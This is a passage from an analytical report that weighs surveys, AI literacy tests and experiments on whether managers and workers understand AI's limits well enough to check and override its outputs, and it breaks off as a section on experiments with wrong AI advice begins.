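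The figure was even higher in a private survey of 1,000 UK business decision-makers, which the polling company Censuswide ran for UnlikelyAI, an AI vendor. TechRound reports that 99% said they checked AI outputs and 87% said they trusted them. Because nearly everyone said they checked, the question cannot separate careful reviewers from careless ones. In large organisations, employees spent an average of 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes verifying, checking or redoing what it produced. A vendor that can offer a more reliable product has a reason to publicise how much time checking takes.

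SAP, which sells business software with AI built in, has published a more reassuring result. Salivio (2026), in *UK firms embed AI in workflows but keep human control*, reports that 79% of more than 750 UK IT decision-makers said AI assistants had increased productivity without reducing human control. The statement combines two claims, so a manager who thought productivity had risen but control had weakened would have to reject all of it, as would one who had seen no change in either.

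Even if all these businesses check their AI outputs thoroughly, their reviewers could still miss most of the errors, as the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did. A company in that position could honestly tell an interviewer that it did significant checking.

### Financial firms that only partly understand their AI

Managers can hardly teach staff a system's weak points if the organisation does not know them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked firms to describe their understanding of the AI technologies in their operations, whether built or bought. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only partial understanding and 34% complete understanding. About 85% of the 118 respondents were in this group, so the percentages represent roughly 46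 and 34 firms.

The Bank and the FCA have no product to promote, but they regulate the firms that answered, and a firm has good reason to tell its regulator that it understands its own systems. This makes an admission of partial understanding more believable than it would be in a consultancy's survey, but it also means the 34% who reported complete understanding may be too high a figure. The question also concerned the firm as a whole, so a lender whose data scientists completely understand a credit model would count among the 34% even if the employees who review the model's decisions had never learned what it leaves out.

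According to the Bank of England, the main reason for partial understanding was that firms used models from other companies. Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and the share was 65% in human resources and 64% in risk and compliance. Methods for explaining models had not solved the problem, since 81% of firms using AI had some way of working out how much each input contributed to a model's output, more than twice the proportion that claimed complete understanding.

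The same survey suggests another reading of PwC's result on accountability. When the Bank and the FCA let firms name everyone accountable for their AI, 72% named executive leadership, 64% developers and data science teams, and 57% the users in business areas. Most firms named at least three people or groups. If CIO.com asked its respondents for only one function, its 63% may hide much shared responsibility. Sharing responsibility has a drawback, since each party may assume that another is doing the checking.

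The regulators published a newer edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October, after giving firms until 31 July to respond (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports 196 respondents, of whom 105 completed the full survey, and warns that changes in the respondents and the questions make comparison with 2024 difficult. The 46% should therefore be read as a 2024 result, from before most current systems existed.

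The conditions that produced it have probably not improved. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers now supply 39% of AI systems and 53% of those that firms rate highest-impact. Although 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. This creates more work for human reviewers, who increasingly have to judge the output of systems their employer did not build.

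### HR chiefs and senior executives

Human resources departments usually organise staff training, so the people who run them need to know what staff should learn. EY's *My message to the CHRO*, an opinion article from the firm's Australian practice, states that only 9% of chief human resources officers can identify the appropriate controls for key AI risks. It also cites EY's Responsible AI Pulse Survey, in which 30% of HR teams had started to develop strategies for a workforce that combines people and AI. Two-thirds of organisations let employees build their own AI agents, which EY considers riskier than using centrally approved systems.

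The phrase "can identify" suggests that EY asked HR chiefs to match risks with controls and then marked their answers. If so, the 9% comes from a small test of knowledge and is more useful than a rating of confidence. But the article gives neither the questions nor the number of people who answered, and almost any group would do badly on a hard enough test. Choosing a control also takes a different skill from recognising a wrong output. An HR chief might fail the test but know that recruiters need training on a CV-sorting tool, or pass it without being able to say where the tool goes wrong. EY advises companies on responsible AI, so it too gains if executives conclude that they need help.

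Executives were more generous about their own abilities in a survey for La Fosse, a company that supplies technology staff. IT Brief UK's *C-suite seen as biggest source of workplace AI risk* (2026) reports that Censuswide questioned 2,020 people working in technology in the UK, including 545 top executives (the "C-suite") and 388 directors. Of the executives, 70% described themselves as very confident in their AI expertise. The article gives these figures for other employees' confidence in their leaders' AI capabilities:

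| Respondents | Confident in leaders' AI capabilities |
|---|---|
| Senior management | 50% |
| Directors | 48% |
| Middle management | 36% |
| Entry level | 33% |
| Intermediate level | 27% |

As with PwC's figures, the thresholds may not match. "Very confident" is a specific answer, and the article does not say which answers count as confidence for the other groups. La Fosse also treats the entry-level results as only indicative because few people at that level took part. A low rating does not show that the leaders are incompetent, because junior staff see little of how executives use AI, just as CIOs see little of how claims handlers use it.

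The executives' other answers are harder to dismiss. While 70% were very confident in their expertise, 65% acknowledged that people at the most senior level made AI decisions without the right expertise. At least 35% must have said both. Their answers could be consistent if each was thinking of other senior colleagues, but they cannot all be right that only others lack the expertise. 78% admitted using AI for work they were not trained to do, and 40% reported that AI errors had seriously affected the business. Even very confident executives had often seen AI go wrong, apparently without losing much confidence.

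La Fosse, which recruits technology specialists and so has a commercial interest in the answer, concludes that boards need more AI expertise. In its survey, 80% of executives agreed that a dedicated specialist should sit on the board. Executives and directors made up 46% of respondents, far more than their share of any normal workforce, so the survey overstates how often AI decisions are made without the right expertise. The overall finding that 52% of tech workers had seen this happen depends heavily on that mix, but the comparison between seniority levels does not.

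### How far to trust a manager's confidence

Managers are a good source on some questions, such as whether reviewers may reject an output, whether the organisation has a checking procedure, and who has to explain a bad decision afterwards. If anyone had surveyed managers in Poland's employment services, some could have accurately reported that they forbade overrides. Managers' confidence also matters for budgets, because an executive who is sure that staff can already override AI has little reason to pay for training.

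A manager is a much poorer source on the detection rate, because she rarely sees the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 AI outputs a month and override 30, of which 20 are wrong and 10 are correct. If the first team's batch contained 20 wrong outputs and the second team's contained 50, the first team caught every error and the second missed 30. Both managers see 30 overrides, 20 of them justified, and may feel equally confident. The second manager has no way of knowing about the missed errors unless somebody complains, and a rejected job applicant seldom learns that the software misread his CV.

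Experience may even make this worse. Managers see each justified override as a success, so those who have seen many will grow more confident no matter how many errors staff missed. La Fosse's executives are a partial exception because they knew about some errors, but only those that came to light.

A manager's doubt is usually better evidence than her confidence, because respondents generally want to appear in control and admitting that they are not goes against their interest. The financial firms that told their regulators they only partly understood their AI had more to lose than most. Doubt expressed to a company that sells a remedy is weaker evidence, because the company may have designed its questions to draw it out. Doubt also does not measure performance, since an anxious manager may have excellent reviewers.

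None of these surveys compared managers' confidence with their own reviewers' results, so they don't show whether confident organisations catch more errors than doubtful ones. Employees at least know how closely they read an output before accepting it and whether they had time to, but neither they nor their managers can count the errors that employees missed.

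## What staff say in surveys

Employees know things that their managers can only guess at, such as whether they read an AI output before using it. In surveys, they report how well they understand AI, whether they check what it produces and what training they have had. One answer doesn't imply another, since a worker who feels confident about AI may never check its output, and one who checks carefully may have had no training.

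### How well workers think they understand AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest university-led survey, covers 48,340 adults in 47 countries, questioned between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 32,352 were in work, including some business owners and self-employed people. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, paid for part of the study, but researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it independently.

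Just over half of all adults (52%) rated their knowledge of AI as at least moderate. Slightly more (55%) agreed, at least somewhat, that they could judge the accuracy of AI responses, which is close to the skill an override requires. The researchers think people feel able to use AI well because the tools are easy to operate. But ease of use doesn't help people judge whether an answer is right.

The report gives lower figures for employees than for adults in general. Only 46% of employees had at least moderate knowledge of AI, and 51% believed they could use it effectively, compared with 60% of all adults. This is odd, because more employees had some training (47% against 39%). The 46% and 51% are identical to the figures for all adults in advanced economies, so the report may have included them by mistake.

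Wider use of AI at work does not seem to have made people feel better informed about it. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while people's average rating of their own knowledge stayed the same. This could be because many users were new to AI, or because the tools changed faster than people could learn them.

Newer surveys give figures from 13% to 86%, depending on the question. The 86% comes from Culture Amp, which sells software for surveying employees. ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now is admit* reports that the company polled 112,000 people worldwide, and that 86% of those using AI said they understood its risks at work. The respondents worked for just 123 businesses, according to TechRadar's *A huge amount of employees are being encouraged to use AI* (September 2026). The large sample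 makes the figure precise for those businesses, but they may not be typical employers, particularly if they are Culture Amp's customers.

Hable, a company that sells training in digital tools, surveyed 262 UK workers, many of them in the public sector, and published the results in February 2026. *UK staff confident with AI but lack training & strategy* (Williams, 2026) reports that 71% felt somewhat or very confident using AI tools. *Most workers confident using AI but lack formal training, finds Hable* (Workplace Journal, 2026) gives the figure as three in five, perhaps mistakenly using the 60% who had received company-wide messages about AI. Hable asked about using the tools, not about catching the tools' errors.

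Head Topics' *UK Workers Spend Seven Hours Weekly Correcting AI Errors* reports that 13% of workers surveyed felt confident they could identify fake sources or references in AI-generated documents. The survey covered 2,000 UK workers and was done for Arden University, which argues that staff need better AI training.

These results could all be true. Someone who has heard that AI invents references can honestly tell Culture Amp that they understand the risks, and tell Arden that they would struggle to spot an invented one. "Risks" also covers leaked data and lost jobs, so the 86% figure may be a poor measure of how many staff know about AI's errors. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* reports that 28% of 2,900 full-time UK workers surveyed in 2026 worried about being able to identify errors and bias, fewer than worried about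 becoming dependent on AI (42%) or losing critical skills (35%). If Arden's and Henley's samples are comparable, many workers are neither confident that they could spot AI's errors nor worried about it.

### How often they check its output

Of the employees in the Melbourne study who used AI, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% combines the 42% who relied on unevaluated output at least sometimes with the 24% who did so rarely, so someone who had done it only once would count. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, the university's own summary, gives the 66% without this breakdown.

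The researchers also asked employees how often they engaged critically with AI, for instance by verifying its accuracy or considering its limitations before making a decision. On average, 48% said they did so most of the time or always. That is much better than the headline implies, but still poor for an employer whose only safeguard is the person using the tool.

British workers appear more careless in a survey that Censuswide ran for O'Reilly, which sells online learning. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, from October 2026, reports that only 24% of 2,000 UK workers verified an AI answer before proceeding. The article does not give the question's wording, so the 24% could be those who always verify, or those who picked verifying from a list of possible next steps. It's also unclear whether the percentage includes people who never use AI. If it does,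 and 64% of workers use AI, as in Arden's survey, the 24% would be about 38% of users.

In O'Reilly's other result, 39% said they had acted on AI answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. This is easier to interpret because workers were describing an experience rather than rating their own diligence. The true share is probably higher, since people can't report acting on wrong answers they still believe.

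Employers gave DSIT a more reassuring account, with 84% of businesses that used AI reporting some or significant human input or checking. The two accounts can both be true, because a firm can truthfully say it checks AI outputs even if only one employee does.

### What training they have had

Estimates of how many workers have had AI training vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. A YouGov poll for The Access Group, a business software company, asked British employees about their own efforts with AI. HR Grapevine's *'New territory'* (2026) reports that 70% of those using AI were simply experimenting with it and 19% had taken training. IT Brief UK's *UK tech workers demand better AI training from employers* (2026) reports that 58% of the 2,000 UK tech workers surveyed by La Fosse, a technology recruiter, had received formal training.

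| Sponsor | Respondents | What counted as training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | UK workers | Training related to their role | 16% |
| The Access Group | British employees using AI | Training they had actively taken | 19% |
| Hable | UK workers | Training, or resources to help them use AI | 32% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers in 47 countries | Any AI training or education, inside or outside work | 47% |
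| La Fosse | UK tech workers | Formal training | 58% |

The lowest figure is for role-related training, the kind most likely to help staff override AI. Another 35% of O'Reilly's respondents had received no AI training or guidance in the past year, and about half had received something more general. Even role-related training might only teach people to write better prompts. None of these figures measures how many workers had learned where the system they use goes wrong.

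Hable's results show that confidence depends little on training. If 71% were confident and only 32% had training or resources, at least 39% were confident without either, or without knowing of any. Hable thinks they gained their confidence from using ChatGPT at home and Microsoft Copilot at work. Such practice plausibly makes people more fluent, but a user who accepts a wrong answer and never learns it was wrong will also gain confidence.

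Managers have a higher opinion of the training on offer than the British workers who answered O'Reilly and Hable. The standards body BSI polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets for *Human by Design* (2026), published in November, and almost three-quarters were confident in the training their staff were offered on using AI outputs. BSI did not ask the employees, and it accepts that they "may tell a different story".

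Using AI seems to make people more aware of the training they lack. The job site Indeed surveyed more than 80,000 workers in eight countries, and FE News' *UK among global leaders on workplace AI use, but deep divide opens* reports that AI users were more likely than non-users to say they were undertrained. If complaints about training increase after an employer introduces AI, they may therefore come from staff who have begun to notice the AI's weak points.

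In the Melbourne study, trained staff were more likely than untrained staff to engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). But they were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), a broad category that includes putting confidential data into public tools and hiding their use of AI. Trained staff use AI more, but that did not fully explain the difference. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trained staff may trust AI too much, or may feel that their knowledge entitles them to decide how to use it. Training might also have taught them to recognise their own behaviour as inappropriate.

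Both differences were small, with training accounting for about 3% of the variation in each kind of behaviour. They are also only correlations, and employers may train the people who already use AI most. Still, the study found more complacent use among trained staff, which counts against the training part of the claim in Melbourne Business School's summary that a lack of training, guidance and governance "appears to be fuelling" such use.

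### Why people who know the risks may not check

Culture Amp's 86% and O'Reilly's 24% don't together show that workers are reckless, because the two companies asked different people different questions. The Melbourne researchers asked the same people about both understanding and checking, and found that AI literacy was the strongest predictor of critical engagement. People who said they understood AI were more likely to say they checked it. Some of this link may be artificial, because people who like to appear competent will give flattering answers to both questions.

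Wording probably explains part of the remaining conflict. People can easily agree that they understand a risk, but "verify" suggests a specific act, such as opening a source. A worker who reads through a draft email and corrects a name may not think of that as verification.

Many tasks are also not worth much checking. In September 2026 Deloitte published a survey of some 25,000 UK workers by the pollster Ipsos. Sandle reports in *UK workers spend nearly £1 billion of their own money on AI* that their most popular uses of AI were searching for information, drafting emails and creating summaries, and that it saved them an average of 70 minutes a week. A few thorough checks would use up that saving, which is about 14 minutes per working day. UnlikelyAI, the vendor whose survey estimated the hours staff spend checking, calls the resulting fatigue "AI burnout", according to Onrec's *AI mistrust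 is making work slower not faster*.

Suppose that an AI tool gets 5% of its summaries wrong, and that a worker who spends three minutes checking each one catches 60% of the errors. She will catch about one error for every 33 summaries she checks, which takes her 100 minutes. She is right not to check if a colleague could sort out a wrong summary in ten minutes, but she should check every time if the summary might go into the file that decides someone's benefits.

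Low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, though. Searching for information is one of the most common uses, and a wrong answer to a factual question may look sensible to someone who doesn't know the answer. Workers who have acted on wrong answers also know that skipping the check can lead to mistakes.

Some people know that they should check and still don't. Even among the trained employees in the Melbourne study, nearly half did not engage critically with AI most of the time. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use (a moderate correlation of 0.31). Almost half were concerned about being left behind if they did not use AI. Someone who adopted a tool to keep up with the workload is unlikely to slow down for a check that usually finds nothing, and their learned carelessness grows with each week in which nothing goes wrong.

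An employer needs to know which of these explanations applies before deciding what to do. Telling workers more about AI's failures will not help if they already know about them but have no time to check, and workers who skip the check only when an error would be harmless do not need to change.

### Health care, recruitment and technology

The Melbourne study covered 18 industries and found no differences between them in complacent or inappropriate use of AI, once the researchers had allowed for how often people used it. This is rough evidence that workers don't skip checks only when little is at stake, because if they did, people in riskier jobs should report less careless use. Employees in health care and social assistance were among the least likely to use AI regularly (between 43% and 47% did, compared with 58% of all employees) and had some of the lowest trust in it at work (no more than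 48%, compared with 53% overall), but they were apparently no more careful than other workers when they did use it.

This is weak evidence about doctors and social workers, because the sector also employs receptionists and accountants, and the researchers did not design the industry samples to be representative. A nurse who uses a chatbot to tidy a rota faces no higher stakes than an office worker doing the same. The result is therefore a poor guide to how clinicians treat a diagnostic system's output, where an error could harm a patient and their professional training gives them an independent way to judge.

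Human resources (HR) staff help decide who gets a job, and EU law treats the use of AI in those decisions as high-risk. UNLEASH's *The risk of HR's inaction on AI is to be sidelined* (2025) reports a Culture Amp survey of 237 HR professionals around the world, in which 79% regularly used generative AI and 77% were self-taught. People can learn a lot about a chatbot by trying it out, but they are less likely to discover this way that a CV-sorting tool undervalues some kinds of applicant, because they never see how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

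Of the technology workers in La Fosse's survey, 92% used AI every day, so they should have the best chance of understanding it. SecurityBrief UK reports that only 37% always verified AI's outputs before using them, although 67% had seen AI cause a mistake in their organisation. "Always" is a strict standard, since a programmer may reasonably accept a trivial suggestion without testing it. But the 37% is close to the 38% that O'Reilly's figures might imply for AI users in general, so there is no clear sign that technical knowledge makes people check more.

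Many of the same workers said their training had been too basic for their roles, and only 23% of the group wanted more on the fundamentals of AI. More of them wanted practical instruction on the tasks and risks of their own jobs. These preferences don't prove that practical training works, and people can misjudge how well they know the basics, but they do suggest that few experienced users would choose to take another introductory course.

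### What workers hide or cannot see

Gillespie and colleagues warn that the Melbourne survey, though anonymous, may understate careless use because respondents like to present themselves well. Many workers also hide their use of AI. In Deloitte's survey, 31% used generative AI without their employer's knowledge. Censuswide surveyed another 2,000 UK workers in September 2026, and Imperial College London published the results. CDR's Czech article *Nejdřív se báli říct „nevím“. Teď se zaměstnanci bojí přiznat, že používají AI* (2026) reports that 35% of the youngest group, Generation Z, regarded using AI as a form of dishonesty, and 26% feared that colleagues would think less of them for it.

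CDR also describes research by a company called Use.AI, in which 37% of respondents had pretended to know something at work within the previous six months. People who do this in front of colleagues may well do it in a questionnaire, especially one that asks whether they understand the risks of a tool they use every day.

Admissions of carelessness are more believable than claims of diligence, but they are also biased, because people find it more comfortable to blame AI for a mistake than to take full responsibility. Some of the 56% in the Melbourne study who said they had made mistakes because of AI may have been mostly at fault themselves.

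Workers report more misconduct by others than by themselves. In the Melbourne study, 47% admitted using AI in ways that some might consider inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. Almost half of Arden's respondents had corrected or completely redone a colleague's inaccurate AI work. Such figures can exaggerate the number of careless people, since several colleagues may report the same person. But they also include some errors that the person responsible never noticed.

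Self-ratings of understanding are the least reliable answers, because people cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they do not know they have, and their ratings often differ from their test scores. Honest answers about checking can also mislead. A worker who opens every cited source and one who only rereads the paragraph would both tell a pollster that they always verify AI outputs.

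## Tests of what people know about AI's limits

A test with right answers can reveal knowledge gaps that a survey misses. Several research teams have published AI literacy tests of this kind since 2024. Others have compared people's confidence in AI answers with how often those answers are right, which is closer to what a reviewer has to judge.

### Self-ratings and test questions

On a self-rating scale, people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves. A performance-based test has a marking key, so people cannot raise their score by overrating themselves. Participants in *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* took both. They rated the statement "I have a solid understanding of artificial intelligence" from 1 to 6 and answered 31 test questions. One question was what makes AI intelligent. The options were that it can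 walk and talk, that it has an artificial brain, that it is at least as intelligent as humans, and that it acts rationally to achieve a goal. The last is presumably the right answer.

Most questions in these tests are about AI in general. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* describes a test for university students with questions ranging from recognising everyday uses of AI to distinguishing supervised from unsupervised learning (training a model with or without labelled examples). Some of the test's questions may need replacing as the technology changes.

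Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to people's work in *How to Assess AI Literacy* by writing questions for schoolteachers. In one, teachers choose which of four classroom tasks based on a video game best suits a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its answers more varied. The right answer is brainstorming new character designs, and one wrong answer is writing a detailed guide to the game's maps. A teacher who gets this right knows something about when a chatbot's variety is useful, but may still not notice a mistake in a map guide the chatbot wrote.

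### How well self-ratings match test scores

Self-ratings are a very poor guide to test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which the same people rated themselves and took a test. It found an average correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.047 to 0.156, and even at its upper end, self-ratings would account for less than 3% of the variation in scores.

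All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so the average might differ elsewhere. The largest, with 2,131 German-speaking adults, reports a correlation and a significance level that are inconsistent with each other. The smallest, *Meta AI literacy scale*, found the highest correlation, 0.21 among 120 adults, and interprets it as evidence that the questionnaire and the test overlap. They do, but so weakly that a manager who used the questionnaire to choose reviewers would often pick the wrong people.

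The remaining study, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), suggests that the tests are reliable. Scores on a new 51-question test had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test but only 0.04 with self-ratings. The two tests were measuring much the same thing, which the self-ratings were not. The study also cites research showing that people often misjudge how much they know about other subjects.

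Self-ratings can correlate weakly with test scores even when people judge themselves accurately, because the two may cover different skills. A worker can truthfully say she is skilled at using a chatbot and still fail a question about supervised learning. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by writing self-ratings and test questions on the same four themes: understanding AI, using it, evaluating it, and its ethics. Among 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers who completed both, correlations between the different parts still ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Some overrated themselves and others did the opposite, so an employer cannot correct self-ratings by lowering them all.

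Tests also seem to predict what people can do with AI better than self-ratings do. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) gave 83 students a 20-question test on generative AI and then had them work on tasks with a chatbot. Students with higher test scores did better on the tasks, but those who rated their ChatGPT skills more highly did not. The sample was small, and doing well with a chatbot is a broader skill than catching its mistakes.

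### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between someone's confidence and how often they are right. In the standard example, which Koch (2026) gives in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence in a set of judgements is right in about 70% of them. Reviewers also need discrimination, the ability to be more confident about right outputs than wrong ones.

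Suppose an AI system produces ten summaries, seven right and three wrong. Three reviewers each estimate how likely each summary is to be right.

| Reviewer | Confidence in the seven right summaries | Confidence in the three wrong summaries | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 20 points |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Cara | 95% | 75% | 26 points |

A reviewer's calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured separately for the estimates at each confidence level and weighted by the number of estimates in each group. Ana is 90% confident and the summaries are 70% accurate, so her error is 20 points. Cara's seven high estimates are 5 points too low, since all of those summaries are right, and her three lower estimates are 75 points too high, since all three of those summaries are wrong. Her error is therefore 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 75 = 26 points.

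Ben is perfectly calibrated, but he cannot tell which summaries to check. Cara has the worst calibration of the three, yet she will find every error if she checks the summaries she is least sure of. Calibration still helps an organisation decide how much checking to do, but when a reviewer can check only some outputs, the share of errors they catch depends mainly on discrimination.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that someone was more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one. Cara's AUC is 1, and Ana's and Ben's are both 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.

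### Overestimating work done with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge their own performance when they use AI. Their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* as "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser". Americans from an online research panel answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside them. They had to prompt it at least once per problem, with no upper limit. After each problem they rated their confidence in the answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

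In a second study, the researchers added a group who worked without AI and promised participants extra money for an accurate estimate.

| Group | Participants | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

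People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by about four points, even when they expected to be paid for an accurate estimate. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes this to AI. The first study gives some support for that, because its participants overestimated their scores more than a large earlier sample who had answered the same problems without AI. But the second study makes a fairer comparison, because both groups came from the same panel and had the same incentive. In that study, AI raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, and those who worked without it were just as overconfident.

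People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters more for overriding, and participants did this badly with or without AI. In the first study, their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when their answer was right and 77 when it was wrong. Their average AUC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence did not indicate whether an answer was right. In the second study, the average AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. A reviewer who used her confidence to decide what to check would do only a little better than one who chose at random.

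ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than either group of participants who used it. Participants may have rejected some of its correct answers or prompted it less effectively than the researchers did. According to Aalto University, most rarely sent more than one prompt per problem.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". He suggested that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

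That is too strong a reading of these results. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and skill in the practical use of AI had no clear link with overestimation in either study. More importantly, Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Someone inclined to think well of themselves will probably report both a good understanding of AI and a high score on the problems, which would produce this correlation even if knowledge of AI had no effect. Since self-ratings are a poor guide to test scores, the result is weak evidence about people who know a lot about AI.

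In the second study, participants who claimed more technical understanding were also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21 with AUC). This is a reason not to choose reviewers by their claimed expertise, but the first study found no clear link, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### What users can tell from a model's answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Researchers can use these probabilities to work out the model's confidence in an answer, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared this hidden confidence with users' confidence in the same answers. In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers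 and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

The models' hidden confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than participants' estimates did. Its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. Those explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

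On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were right more often than they were. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. A participant who expected a chatbot to perform as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions does less to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since about half the answers were wrong and there were plenty of errors to find.

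Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements of about nine words. The extra detail did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the researchers' analysis suggests the difference was due to chance. A reviewer who takes a long explanation as a sign of a reliable answer is therefore likely to miss more errors.

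People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt, placing less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". When the researchers selected only the responses in which the wording matched the model's hidden confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, so nobody had used a system that worked this way. Still, it suggests that part of what looks like users' ignorance is a lack of information about the model's confidence, which a course on AI could not supply.

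Better discrimination still did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, but the model had been right in 39% of those cases, so the changes did slightly more harm than good. Given a model accuracy of about half, these figures suggest that participants overrode roughly 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the correct ones. They had some sense of which answers were weak, but didn't know enough about the subjects to correct them. This fits *Beyond AI advice*, which models a person's own accuracy as a limit on how many of the AI's errors they can correct.

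### Predicting where a model will fail

A reviewer who has used a system for a while decides what to check based on what she has seen it get right and wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of generalisation by collecting about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people using a model's performance on one question to predict its performance on another.

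People used a model's answers to some questions to judge how it would do on others, and they did so consistently enough for the researchers to predict their judgements. But the models did not always perform as people expected. When mistakes were costly, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. An impressive answer can lead people to trust a model with questions it will get wrong, whereas they stop trusting a weaker model sooner.

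Experience with human colleagues probably encourages this mistake. An accountant who sees a trainee solve a difficult tax problem can assume that the trainee can also add up a column of figures. A language model that can do the harder task may not be able to do the easier one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that the versatility of language models can create an illusion of universal competence, which hides their weaknesses in particular fields.

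The result from Vafa and colleagues is early. Today's models are much more accurate than GPT-4, so GPT-4's particular mistakes are a poor guide to theirs. People's habit of generalising from human abilities may change more slowly than the models do. People's predictions could improve with experience, or get worse as rarer errors give them fewer chances to learn.

### Whether AI literacy is the knowledge an override needs

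Staff have to predict a particular system's errors to know which outputs to override, and general AI literacy tests mostly don't measure that ability. A recruiter could answer every question about machine learning correctly without knowing that her employer's CV-sorting tool handles career breaks badly. A child protection worker might fail the same test but know which information her agency's risk score leaves out.

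Verí also treats knowledge of AI and good reliance on it as separate things to measure, since a person may know a lot about AI and still rely on it poorly, or check it carefully without much technical knowledge. The review, for which Verí classified the tests alone, found no validated test that covered everything a person needs to supervise an AI agent, such as limiting its permissions, noticing when its plan no longer fits and checking whether it has really finished. Verí does describe a workplace assessment whose realistic tasks revealed practical skills that general tests had missed.

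General knowledge can help staff recognize that references may be invented or that a fluent answer may be wrong, and those of Jin's students who had more of this knowledge did better with a chatbot. In another study that Verí reviews, of 800 Israeli adults, those who scored higher on questions about how people establish knowledge trusted generative AI less. But distrust alone does not make someone a good reviewer, because a person who becomes equally suspicious of every output will have a higher false override rate as well as a higher detection rate.

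Most of the people in these studies were students, teachers or members of online panels, and the experiments did not test staff on their employer's system. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose multiple-choice questions that most participants would find hard to answer unaided. An insurance claims handler knows far more about her subject and may have seen the same system fail before, so she could well be better than the participants at telling right outputs from wrong ones. But she has a queue of claims waiting, and nobody asks her to estimate the probability that each output is right.

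An employer could test whether an employee understands the limits of its AI system by showing her past outputs from that system, including some known to be wrong, and asking how likely each is to be right. Whether she was less confident about the wrong outputs would matter more than her average confidence.

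## Experiments with wrong AI advice

Researchers test whether people override AI by asking them to decide cases with AI advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they reject the wrong advice. A reviewer's estimate of an output's reliability doesn't show whether she would override it, because she may suspect that it is wrong and accept it anyway.

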